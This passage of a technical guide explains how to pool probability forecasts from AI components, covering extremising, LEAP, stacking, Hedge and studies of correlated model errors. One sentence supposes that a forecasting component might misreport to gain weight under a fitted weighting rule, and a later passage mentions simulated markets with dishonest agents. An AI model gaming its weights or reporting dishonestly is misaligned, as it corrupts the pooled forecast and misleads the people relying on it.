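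The theorem does not justify sharpening an average of repeated samples, because the samples are usually not calibrated. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.7 and a model's samples scatter between 0.6 and 0.8, events given 0.8 happen only 70% of the time. Averaging the samples gives 0.7, which needs no sharpening.

Forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of days until the company files, have the same problem. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Stephen Hora with proving this in 2004. A builder can instead average the components' quantiles, taking the mean of their medians, the mean of their 90th percentiles, and so on. *A Kernel Score Perspective* finds that this improves calibration but, under the paper's assumptions, still leaves the combined forecast miscalibrated.

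### Extremising

A builder rarely knows exactly how much evidence the components share. The usual compromise is extremising, which moves the pooled forecast further from the prior by an adjustable amount. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log-odds of p by a. A factor of 2.5, the value they use as an illustration, turns the linear pool of 0.733 into 0.926. A factor of 1 changes nothing. If the prior is 0.5, a factor of 3 on the logarithmic pool of three components is the same as adding their log-odds, so factors between 1 and 3 cover the range between complete overlap and none. On the listing question, a factor of 1.5 gives 0.849 and a factor of 2 gives 0.909. When the prior is not 0.5, the factor should multiply the distance from the prior's log-odds.

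Baron and colleagues give two reasons why averages are too cautious. First, the probability scale has ends. If the evidence supports 0.9, a random error can raise a forecast by at most 0.1 but lower it by up to 0.9, so errors pull the mean towards the middle. The median does not have this problem, and averaging log-odds largely avoids it. Second, careful forecasters know they are missing information and shade their forecasts towards 0.5. Each is right to do so, but a group that jointly holds most of the information should be less cautious. This shading affects the median and the average of log-odds as much as the mean. If it multiplies every forecaster's log-odds by c, multiplying by 1/c undoes it.

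The builder can use this difference to separate shading from random error. The factor that works best on the median measures the shading, and any extra factor needed for the mean measures random error. Repeated samples from one model should contain only random error, which taking the median or averaging the log-odds already deals with. Forecasts from agents with different documents may also need a correction for shading, if the agents shade their forecasts as careful people do. A language model that overstates its confidence may need a factor below 1, which Baron and colleagues also found in some of their later data on people.

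They recommend averaging the forecasts first and then extremising the average. Extremising each forecast before averaging also pushes those on the wrong side of 0.5 further in the wrong direction, and this order did worse in their unpublished data.

Satopää, Baron and four co-authors developed the log-odds version in a separate 2014 article. This version averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by a single factor, which, as Peng and colleagues explain, controls how far the pooled forecast is extremised. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that extremising did well on Satopää and colleagues' geopolitical questions but objects that the factor adds a degree of freedom. The value that would have worked best on old questions may do worse on new ones.

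### Tying the correction to the overlap

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar wanted to derive the size of the correction from the evidence. They model all the information relevant to an event as a pool of tiny particles, some favouring the event and some opposing it. The event happens if the sum of all the particles is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the particles and reports the resulting probability. In the symmetric version of the model, every forecaster sees the same fraction δ of the pool, and any two share a fraction λ of the particles they each see.

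The model works with probits, which stretch the probability scale much as log-odds do but use the normal distribution. The best pooled forecast multiplies the average probit of N forecasters by

γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

The table applies this to the forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, assuming that the prior is 0.5 and that each component has seen a fifth of the relevant information.

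| Shared part of each component's evidence | Multiplier | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.754 |
| 80% | 1.18 | 0.790 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 0.864 |
| 20% | 2.54 | 0.959 |
| 0% | 4.24 | 0.998 |

The multiplier falls quickly once the components share any evidence, and when they share half of it, most of the reason for a large correction is gone. The figure in the last row is higher than the 0.969 from adding log-odds. The two models make different assumptions about how evidence determines the outcome, so even a builder who is sure that the components share no evidence has no single correct number to use.

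We can estimate δ and λ from the forecasts alone, because well-informed forecasts tend to lie further from the prior and forecasts that share a lot of evidence tend to be close together. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tried this on 123 geopolitical events, using the forecasts of 44 superforecasters. The linear pool had a Brier score of 0.132, the average of log-odds 0.128 and the partial-information model 0.123. They present this as a demonstration, not a thorough test, and only 23 of the events happened.

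They also report that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising. The members know a lot and work together, so each forecast already contains most of what the team knows. In their model, the amount of extremising needed increases with the number and diversity of the forecasters and decreases when the forecasters collaborate or share sources.

The model's main weakness for AI systems is its assumption that forecasts differ only because the evidence does. Random sampling makes a language model's answers vary even when the documents are identical. Treating that variation as a sign of separate evidence would mean extremising a forecast that should be left unchanged.

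### LEAP: asking for likelihoods instead of forecasts

The formula can also be applied to individual pieces of evidence. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed set of documents that an agent has already collected. The usual design, which the paper calls monolithic prediction, gives a model all the documents at once and asks for a forecast. LEAP shows the model each document in a separate call and asks how strongly the document supports or opposes each possible answer. A fixed table turns the replies into likelihoods, and a formula combines these with an explicit prior. Because each document contributes likelihoods rather than a forecast, the prior is counted only once and no extra copies of it have to be subtracted.

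When an option can be true or false independently of the others, strong support typically means the document has a 0.85 probability of appearing if the option is true and 0.15 if it is false. This adds 1.73 to the option's log-odds, and strong opposition subtracts the same amount. With a prior of 0.3, two strongly supporting documents and one strongly opposing document give a probability of 0.71 if all three have full weight. The prior comes from historical data when available, and otherwise from a model call made without the documents.

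LEAP protects the formula from double counting and bad readings in several ways. Each call identifies the source behind its document, and LEAP keeps only one document per source. It repeats each call up to ten times and weakens the likelihood if the answers disagree. On questions with one correct option, it also gives less weight to each further document that favours the same option, whether or not the documents overlap.

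Chen and colleagues tested the method on 347 tasks with five base models. It improved accuracy and the benchmark's composite score for all five, and the Brier score for three. For the other two, the Brier score was slightly worse or almost unchanged. They ran the more detailed comparisons below on 60 of the tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer was right.

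| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Monolithic, given LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| The same, averaged over two samples | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Linear pool | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

Neither LEAP's prior nor its higher token use accounts for most of its advantage over the monolithic method. Giving the monolithic method the same prior closes less than a third of the gap in Brier score, and averaging two of its samples, which uses about as many tokens as LEAP, barely helps. Removing the grouping by source directly measures the effect of double counting. Without the grouping, the system kept 5.1 documents per question instead of 4.4, and this small amount of repetition raised the calibration error from 0.088 to 0.158.

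LEAP also makes a forecast easier to audit, because anyone can remove a document and rerun the formula. On a question about the 2026 Rugby Europe Championship, it gave Georgia, the eventual winner, a probability of 0.80. Removing the official tournament page would have lowered that probability by 0.36.

The evidence for LEAP has limits. More than half of the 347 tasks are research puzzles with existing answers, which Chen and colleagues rewrote mostly as multiple-choice questions. LEAP also beats the monolithic method on the real forecasting questions. However, the detailed comparisons cover only 60 tasks and one small model, so luck could explain the smaller differences between variants. A stronger model might also lose less by reading everything at once. The comparison includes a linear pool but not an extremised one, so it does not show that LEAP beats a simpler correction.

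Calls that read documents in isolation also miss cases where two facts from different documents mean something different together. Grouping by source misses some repetition too. In one of the paper's worked examples, a forecast of Apple's daily high share price, LEAP built the prior from the last seven daily highs and then counted the previous day's high again as evidence. Its central forecast was $250.16, the monolithic forecast was $249.00, and the actual high was $249.41.

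### Judging the overlap

Repeated samples on fixed documents are easy to combine. They use the same evidence, so the builder should average them. Agents that search separately usually find some of the same evidence, and their logs show which pages each one read. The builder should trace those pages to their origins, since two articles may rely on the same press release. The builder can also check for overlap by giving one component everything the others found. If the evidence was separate and pointed in the same direction, the new forecast should lie further in that direction than any of the original ones.

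The builder can also use past questions to check whether the components' evidence was independent. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and three components all report about 0.7. If such events happen about 70% of the time, the components add nothing to one another, and if they happen about 93% of the time, the evidence was independent. Roughly twenty independent questions are enough to tell these extremes apart. Finer distinctions need a longer record, which the builder can also use to fit the factor directly. A frequency near 70% can also mean that the components read different documents but make the same mistakes because of similar training.

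The table shows the expected loss, compared with the correct forecast, from a wrong guess about the overlap when all three components report 0.7.

| Pooled forecast | Brier loss, same evidence | Brier loss, separate evidence | Log-score loss, same evidence | Log-score loss, separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 (average) | 0 | 0.052 | 0 | 0.157 |
| 0.781 (factor 1.5) | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.079 |
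| 0.927 (factor 3) | 0.052 | 0 | 0.227 | 0 |

Treating shared evidence as separate and treating separate evidence as shared are equally bad under the Brier score. Under the log score, the first mistake is worse, and the difference grows with the number of components. With ten components at 0.7, adding their log-odds when the evidence is shared raises the expected loss by 1.93, while averaging them when the evidence is separate raises it by only 0.35. Multiplying the average log-odds by a modest factor such as 1.5 limits the loss from either mistake, but a builder with many components and no information about their sources should stay close to the plain average.

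## Learning weights from past forecasts

A builder who keeps the components' forecasts on resolved questions can use that record to give more accurate components more weight. A few dozen questions can support a small correction, but separate weights for ten models may require several hundred.

### Equal weights and a fitted correction

Equal weights require no record of past forecasts. They are the right weights for repeated samples from one model on one prompt, because any difference between the past scores of, say, the third and seventh samples is luck. Models differ in quality, so equal weights are only a starting point for combining forecasts from different models.

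The smallest step beyond equal weights is to leave them alone and correct their average. Platt scaling, a common way to do this, replaces the log-odds of a forecast with

a × (log-odds) + b,

where the builder chooses a and b to give the best score on past questions. Here a is the extremising factor, applied around 0.5, while b moves every forecast towards "yes" or towards "no". If a is 0.6 and b is −0.3, a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.73 and a forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.43. The builder has to estimate only two numbers, however many components there are.

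### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that would have given the pool the best score on resolved questions. For a linear pool and the Brier score, the builder finds the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σ (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … − y)², summed over n questions,

where y is the outcome, no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, trace the idea to Wolpert in 1992 and extend it to whole probability distributions and any proper scoring rule.

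In ordinary statistics, the components are models that the analyst fits to the same data. A model that has memorised the data would predict them very well and get too much weight, so stacking scores each model on predictions of data points that were left out when it was fitted. A builder who uses already trained language models cannot refit them, but a model could still get too much weight if its training data contain the outcomes.

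With two components, the best weight has a simple formula. Let b₁ and b₂ be their Brier scores and c the average product of their errors, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. The best weight on the first component is

(b₂ − c) / (b₁ + b₂ − 2c).

Suppose two components have Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.18, and the average product of their errors, c, is 0.15. The pool's Brier score is lowest, at 0.1575, when the better component gets a weight of 0.75. That is 0.0025 better than the 0.1600 from equal weights. If c were 0.16, the better component would get all the weight.

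This gain assumes that the builder knows the best weight, but the builder has to estimate it from a limited record. With 100 independent questions, the standard error of the weight in this example is about 0.20, so the estimate could easily be 0.55 or 0.95. An error in either direction makes the pool worse, on average by about 0.1575/n, where 0.1575 is the pool's Brier score and n is the number of questions. Fitted weights therefore beat equal weights only after about 63 questions.

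Each additional weight the builder estimates adds about the same loss of accuracy. Ten components have nine free weights, because the tenth follows from the others. A gain of 0.0025 would then take about 570 questions to make up for the total loss. Requiring that no weight be negative reduces the loss somewhat, and a larger gain makes up for it in fewer questions.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging treats each weight as the probability that a component is the correct model. The builder starts with prior weights and, after each question resolves, multiplies each component's weight by the probability that component gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Raiffa found the same adjustment in an updated linear pool. After many questions, a component's weight is proportional to its prior weight times e raised to its total log score.

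The gap between two components' total scores grows with the number of questions, so a small difference in average score soon becomes a large difference in weight. If one component's log score is better than another's by an average of 0.05 per question, its weight will be about 148 times the other's after 100 questions and 22,000 times after 200.

That is reasonable if one of the components is the correct model, because the weights eventually settle on it. If none is correct, Yao and colleagues explain, the weights still settle on a single component, the one whose forecasts have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Stacking instead chooses the weights that give the best mixture, so it can keep several components permanently.

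Suppose one component is good at politics and another at finance. Each makes calibrated forecasts of 0.9 or 0.1 in its own field and forecasts 0.5 in the other, and 55% of the questions are about politics and the rest are about finance. After 100 questions, Bayesian model averaging typically gives the politics component about 40 times as much weight as the finance component, and after 200 questions about 1,600 times as much. The finance component then has almost no effect on the combined forecast, even on questions about finance.

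| Method | Long-run average log score |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging (politics component alone) | −0.491 |
| Equal weights | −0.441 |
| Stacking (0.58 on the politics component) | −0.440 |

No language model is a correct model of world events, so this weakness applies to almost any AI system. The example also favors equal weights because its two components are almost equally useful. If the finance component forecast at random, stacking would remove it, but equal weighting would still give it half the weight.

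### Hedge

Stacking fits all its weights at once to a finished record. Hedge, also known as exponential weights, starts without a record and changes the weights after each question:

1. Give each of the N components a weight of 1/N, and choose a learning rate η.
2. When a question arrives, return the weighted average of the components' forecasts.
3. When the question resolves, compute each component's loss ℓᵢ, which must lie between 0 and 1. The Brier score meets this condition.
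4. Multiply each component's weight by e^(−ηℓᵢ), rescale the weights to sum to 1, and continue with the next question.

*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes the last step as a Bayesian update in which e^(−ηℓᵢ) replaces the likelihood. If the loss is the negative log score and η is 1, Hedge is the same as Bayesian model averaging.

The usual measure of Hedge's performance is regret, the aggregator's total loss minus that of the best single component in hindsight. After T questions,

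regret ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8.

To see why, let W be the sum of the weights without any rescaling, which starts at 1. If L* is the best component's total loss, that component's weight alone ends at (1/N)e^(−ηL*), so W is at least this large. On each question, W shrinks by a factor of at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the weighted average of the components' losses. This step uses a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma. The pool's own loss is never more than m, because the Brier score curves upwards. If L is the pool's total loss, then

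(1/N)e^(−ηL*) ≤ W ≤ e^(−ηL + Tη²/8),

and taking logarithms gives the bound.

For convex losses between 0 and 1, *MetaCURL* (2024) states that a learning rate of √(8 ln N / T) minimises the regret bound, which is then √(T ln N / 2). With 10 components (N) and 1,000 questions (T), the learning rate is about 0.14 and the regret is at most 34. A simpler proof in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound twice as large.

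The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary chose. But a regret of 34 over 1,000 questions averages 0.034 per question, which is more than the difference between many good models.

The Brier score allows a much tighter bound on regret. If ℓ is the Brier score of a forecast p, then e^(−ℓ/2) is a concave function of p, so the term Tη/8 disappears from the bound when η is 1/2. Regret is then at most 2 ln N, or 4.6 for ten components, regardless of the number of questions. A learning rate of about 0.5 is therefore a better choice than 0.14 when forecasts are scored by the Brier score.

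Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, go further and derive the method with the smallest possible guarantee. On yes/no questions, it multiplies each weight by e^(−2ℓᵢ) and returns

0.5 + (G₀ − G₁)/4, where G_y = −ln Σ wᵢe^(−2(pᵢ − y)²).

The method's regret is at most (ln N)/2, or 1.15 for ten components. (The paper's version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its bound is twice this.) With equal weights, the method gives 0.719 on the listing question, a little below the linear pool's 0.733. If the company files, the weights on the forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 become 0.29, 0.33 and 0.39. Hedge, with its learning rate set from the general bound for three components and 1,000 questions, would leave the weights nearly equal, at 0.331, 0.333 and 0.336.

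A plain weighted average is easier to explain to an auditor, and *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018) notes that the average's bound is worse by only a small constant factor, which is four here.

Vovk and Zhdanov tested their method on forecasts implied by the odds of eight bookmakers for 6,473 football matches and four bookmakers for 10,087 tennis matches. In both sports, the method's total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker so far, even though some bookmakers were poor and the best one in football kept changing. The results looked the same when the weights stayed fixed during matches played at the same time, which matters because forecasting systems usually have many questions open at once and learn the answers in batches.

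All these guarantees compare the pool with the best single component. In the politics and finance example, a system that only matches its best component loses 0.05 in log score per question compared with equal weights. Hedge protects a system from components that turn out to be bad, but unlike stacking, it does not look for the best mixture.

### Pairs of weaker models on ForecastBench

Peng and colleagues tested fitted weights on 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench. They arranged the forecasters in 16 overlapping groups, each with at least 1,000 questions that every member had answered. In each group, they set aside the strongest model and checked whether any two weaker ones combined could match it. For each of the resulting 1,121 pairs, they fitted the weights on about half of the questions and tested them on the rest.

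| Method | Groups in which some pair matched or beat the strongest model | Share of all pairs that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, learned weights | 11 of 16 | 28.1% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 6.2% |
| Log-odds, learned weights | 8 of 16 | 7.5% |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 4.6% |

Learned linear weights also had a lower Brier score than the simple mean for 85% of the pairs. Larger pools added little. With learned linear weights, at least one pool of three matched or beat the strongest model in 12 groups, and at least one pool of four or five did so in 11.

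Peng and colleagues picked the best pair in each group by its score on the test questions, so the figure of 11 groups does not show that a builder could have found those pairs in advance. The largest group has 17 weaker models, which make 136 pairs, and the best of 136 test scores will be partly due to luck. They also chose the strongest model by its test score, which makes it harder to beat, but from at most 18 candidates. The share of all pairs that beat the strongest model does not depend on picking the best pair, and it shows that a pair chosen at random usually fell short.

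Some ForecastBench questions have related parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain in only the first. The random split could put these parts on both sides, so the test questions were not entirely new. In separate analyses of politics and finance, Peng and colleagues kept related parts together. At least one learned linear pair still matched or beat the strongest model in 8 of 12 politics groups and all 9 finance groups.

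A harder problem is that the learned weights did not have to sum to 1. If they sum to less than 1, the pool lowers every forecast, which can improve the score even if the second model contributes nothing. In the five groups with the clearest gains, the weights of the best pair sum to between 0.66 and 0.79. In one finance group, the best pair's weights are 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero for the other model. That pair's Brier score was 0.201, against 0.247 for the strongest single model.

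The log-odds results support the same conclusion. Learned log-odds weights can also have any sum, but unlike small linear weights, they cannot turn two forecasts above 0.5 into a pooled forecast below 0.5. In one group of nine models, learned linear weights let 27 of the 28 pairs match or beat the strongest model, while learned log-odds weights let only 2 do so. The best linear pair in that group has weights of 0.45 and 0.23, so if both models forecast 0.7, the pool returns 0.48. Much of the gain there may come from correcting forecasts that lean too far toward "yes".

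To control for this, Peng and colleagues applied Platt scaling to each weaker model on its own and compared the best corrected model with the strongest uncorrected one. A single corrected model matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, but it matched or beat the best pair in only 2. Correction alone accounts for a good part of the result, and combining two models usually helps further.

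The control does not show how much of the pairs' gain came from combining forecasts and how much from correcting them. The best corrected model was chosen from a much shorter list of candidates than the best pair, so it had fewer chances to score well by luck. Peng and colleagues also fitted the correction to the log score but the pairs' weights to the Brier score, and then judged both by the Brier score. They did not correct the strongest model, although a builder with access to it could do so with the same data. Testing a pair whose weights had to sum to 1 would have separated the two effects more cleanly.

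Pairs of weaker models are also useful in fewer cases than the main result suggests. Only 2 of the 16 groups had a learned linear pair that cost less per input token than the strongest model and performed at least as well.

### Fifteen models and leaked answers

Douven gave 15 language models without web access 254 yes/no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He trained two aggregators on the 160 older questions. One was a logistic regression, which adds up the models' probabilities with fitted weights and converts the sum into a probability, and the other was a small neural network. He tested both on the other 94 questions, which resolved after every model's training data ended.

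| Forecast | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The learned aggregators also beat every individual model. But answering 0.5 to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than all of these except the logistic regression. The models were badly overconfident on new questions, and an aggregator could have gained most of the improvement just by moving their forecasts towards 0.5. Douven did not test a recalibrated average, so his results do not show how much the separate weights contributed.

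He argues that the benefit comes from models that make different mistakes. Nine of the 15 models have negative weights in the logistic regression, so a higher forecast from one of them lowers the pooled forecast. The size of a model's weight is related to how independent its errors are (a rank correlation of 0.48) but not to its accuracy (−0.08). This fits his explanation, although with only 15 models a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance. Negative weights are also common when an analyst fits many similar inputs to few past forecasts.

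Douven also searched for a short formula that approximates the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku's forecast from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function to the difference. It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, almost as well as the logistic regression. He takes this as evidence that a few complementary models provide most of the benefit. But the formula can only return probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73, which also prevents overconfidence. In addition, the network it approximates was trained on about half of the 94 test questions.

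The logistic regression scored better than the equally weighted pool on only 46 of the 94 questions, and its lower average score came from large gains on some of them. The neural network scored better than the pool on 62.

Douven's clearest finding is that models forecast better when their training data may contain the answer, a problem called contamination. All 11 models with questions on both sides of their training cutoff were more accurate on those that resolved before it, by 5 to 26 percentage points. On his original set of 208 questions, most of which resolved before the latest cutoff, the average forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than that of the ten commercial models. On the 94 uncontaminated questions, the gap was 9%.

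Contamination also changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth on the clean questions, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. Weights based on the contaminated scores would have favored models that remembered answers, which doesn't help them forecast future events. Douven acknowledges that his training questions have this problem, so his fitted weights might have done better if he had fitted them on clean questions.

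### When to keep the weights equal

Recording forecasts before the questions resolve, as ForecastBench does, is the surest protection against leaked answers. A builder who starts with old questions should use only those that resolved after every component's training cutoff. Agents that search the web need a further check, because they can find articles that report an old question's outcome.

Even a clean record loses its value when a component changes. If a provider replaces a model, the old scores describe a model the system no longer uses. A new prompt or search tool can have a similar effect. Long shared records are therefore rare. When Peng and colleagues required 4,000 shared questions instead of 1,000, only 22 of their 70 forecasters remained.

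Versions of Hedge can adapt when the best component changes. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) compares the aggregator with a sequence that switches between components several times, and its regret bounds grow roughly with the square root of the number of switches. Ordinary Hedge can respond very slowly, because a component with a large lead must lose all of it before another takes over. A simple remedy is to give every component a minimum weight, such as 2%, so that none has to recover from a weight near zero.

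Fitted weights can also go wrong because they are a reward: a component that adapts to the weighting rule may misreport to gain weight.

Equal weights are safer when the components are similar in quality, when any of them has changed recently, or when the clean record has fewer than about 60 questions per fitted weight. That threshold comes from the earlier example, and a very bad component will be apparent sooner. With fewer questions, the builder can drop obviously bad components, average the rest equally and fit Platt scaling to the average. The scaling corrects shared overconfidence, and that correction may account for much of the gain in both 2026 studies.

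With a longer record, the builder can fit stacked weights on the older questions and test them on the newest ones against this recalibrated average. The comparison is fair only if the stacked pool is recalibrated in the same way. If the stacked weights do only slightly better, moving them halfway back towards equal weights keeps three quarters of the possible gain when they are right and reduces the loss when they are wrong.

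## Choosing components whose errors differ

The builder must choose which components to include as well as how much weight to give each. Picking the most accurate ones is not always best, because they may make the same mistakes. Averaging the forecasts of five near-copies of the best model, for example, leaves their shared mistakes in place.

### The error of an average

Let P be the plain average of several forecasts pᵢ, and let y be the outcome. Each component's error has two parts:

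pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − P) + (P − y).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (pᵢ − P)² + (P − y)² + 2(pᵢ − P)(P − y). The last term vanishes in the average over all components, because the differences pᵢ − P sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(P − y)² = [average of (pᵢ − y)²] − [average of (pᵢ − P)²].

The pool's Brier score is therefore the components' average Brier score minus the spread of their forecasts. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) give this identity in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* and call the spread the ambiguity. If the company in the listing example files, the forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 have an average Brier score of 0.0867 and a spread of 0.0156. The difference, 0.0711, is the Brier score of their average forecast, 0.733.

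The spread is how much better the linear pool's Brier score is guaranteed to be than the average of its components' scores, and a builder can measure it on questions that are still open. If the spread averages 0.002, the pool will improve on that average by only 0.002.

Disagreement alone does not improve a pool. Suppose a fourth component forecasts 0.1 and the company files. The spread rises from 0.016 to 0.087, but the average Brier score rises more, from 0.087 to 0.268, so the pool's score worsens from 0.071 to 0.181.

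Past questions show whether a newcomer would help. Let V be the Brier score of an equally weighted pool of N components, b the newcomer's Brier score, and c the average product of the pool's error and the newcomer's. Adding the newcomer with equal weight improves the pool if

b + 2Nc < (2N + 1)V.

With five components and V = 0.16, the condition is b + 10c < 1.76. A new component with a Brier score of 0.20 is clearly worse than the pool, but adding it still helps if c is below 0.156, which corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.87. As the pool grows, c matters more relative to b.

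### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose that the components' errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and that every pair of components has the same error correlation ρ. The average of N forecasts then has an error variance of

σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

An average of M independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

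M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten components with an error correlation of 0.7 are worth 10/7.3, or about 1.4 independent forecasters. As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ.

| Components | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds the same limit for panels of language models that judge other models' answers. If the judges tend to be wrong about the same answers, adding more judges provides little extra evidence, even when they all agree.

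For forecasts of uncertain events, the formula can understate the benefit of pooling, because every component's error includes the same randomness in the outcome. Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance, and ten components miss that figure by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their errors against the outcome have a correlation of 0.95, so the formula treats the ten as equivalent to 1.04 independent forecasters. But averaging them improves the expected Brier score from 0.220 to 0.211, and the best possible score is 0.210.

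### How similar the errors are

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how strongly the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro correlated on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Each model gave a probability without searching for news. Pairwise correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average.

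Luck in the outcomes accounts for part of the 0.77 correlation, so Spiro's conclusion that the three models act as a single forecaster with some noise is too strong. Spiro also cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. However, correlation does not measure bias that is the same on every question. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and pooling their forecasts would preserve that bias.

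*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different family. The models chose between one right and one wrong answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. The answers were already known, so luck in the outcomes did not affect the figures. The average error correlation was 0.68 between separate runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. For ten components, these correlations correspond to 1.4 and 2.2 effective forecasters.

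In another of the paper's experiments, agents running the same Llama model bet on the answers in a simulated market. Accuracy was between 66.0% and 69.6% with 5, 10, 20 or 40 agents, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The effective number of independent agents stayed between 1.41 and 1.48. The correlation between errors was 0.64 to 0.68 in these markets and 0.59 when the same model ran separately, possibly because agents in the markets saw the current price before betting. The paper's headline figure of 0.70 comes from markets that also included dishonest agents.

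In the largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% for the 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers would seem plausible to almost anyone.

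### What makes models err together

Kim and colleagues found that models agree more on wrong answers if they come from the same company, share a base architecture or are similar in size. But these traits do not identify every pair of models that make similar errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

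More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those common features. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that give the right answer will appear to share an error when the key is wrong. If the rest of the overlap is real, choosing several of the strongest models from different companies gives less variety in errors than one would expect from models built separately.

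*Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a similar family effect among 17 models that answer questions about images. The error correlation averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. The paper puts the effective number of voters at 2.86, but its measure gives higher values than the formula above, which would give between 1.5 and 1.8 for correlations in that range.

Begin and colleagues looked for a cause in training by comparing saved versions of three models from before and after preference optimization. This step trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely.

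| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The rise in the Princeton model is the hardest to interpret because the model was barely better than guessing before preference optimization, and random guesses have uncorrelated errors. The Tulu models were more accurate to begin with and their correlation also rose, so they are stronger evidence that preference optimization raises the correlation.

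These correlations are between runs of the same model, so they show that preference optimization makes a model more repetitive, but not that it makes models from different companies more alike. Repetition is not necessarily harmful, since the larger Tulu model's accuracy rose by ten percentage points. The experiment also included only one dataset, whose focus on misconceptions may raise the correlations, and no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

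Adding random noise can make errors less correlated but also lower accuracy. When Begin and colleagues raised Llama's temperature from 0.3 to 1.5, the error correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.21, and accuracy fell from 71% to 62%. The higher temperature made the runs differ without giving any of them new knowledge. Giving the agents different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. The apparent gain in accuracy was within the margin of error.

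### When a less accurate model earns its place

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked which models a system should use if it can make only five forecasts per question. All four authors work for Mantic, a London company with its own AI forecasting system. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had further training in forecasting. Each model read the same research on 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament.

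They then scored all 101 possible teams of five forecasts with no more than three from any one model. Each team's forecast was a linear pool, clipped to between 0.05 and 0.95. The score was a rescaled log score that gives 0 points for a forecast of 50% and 100 for perfect foresight.

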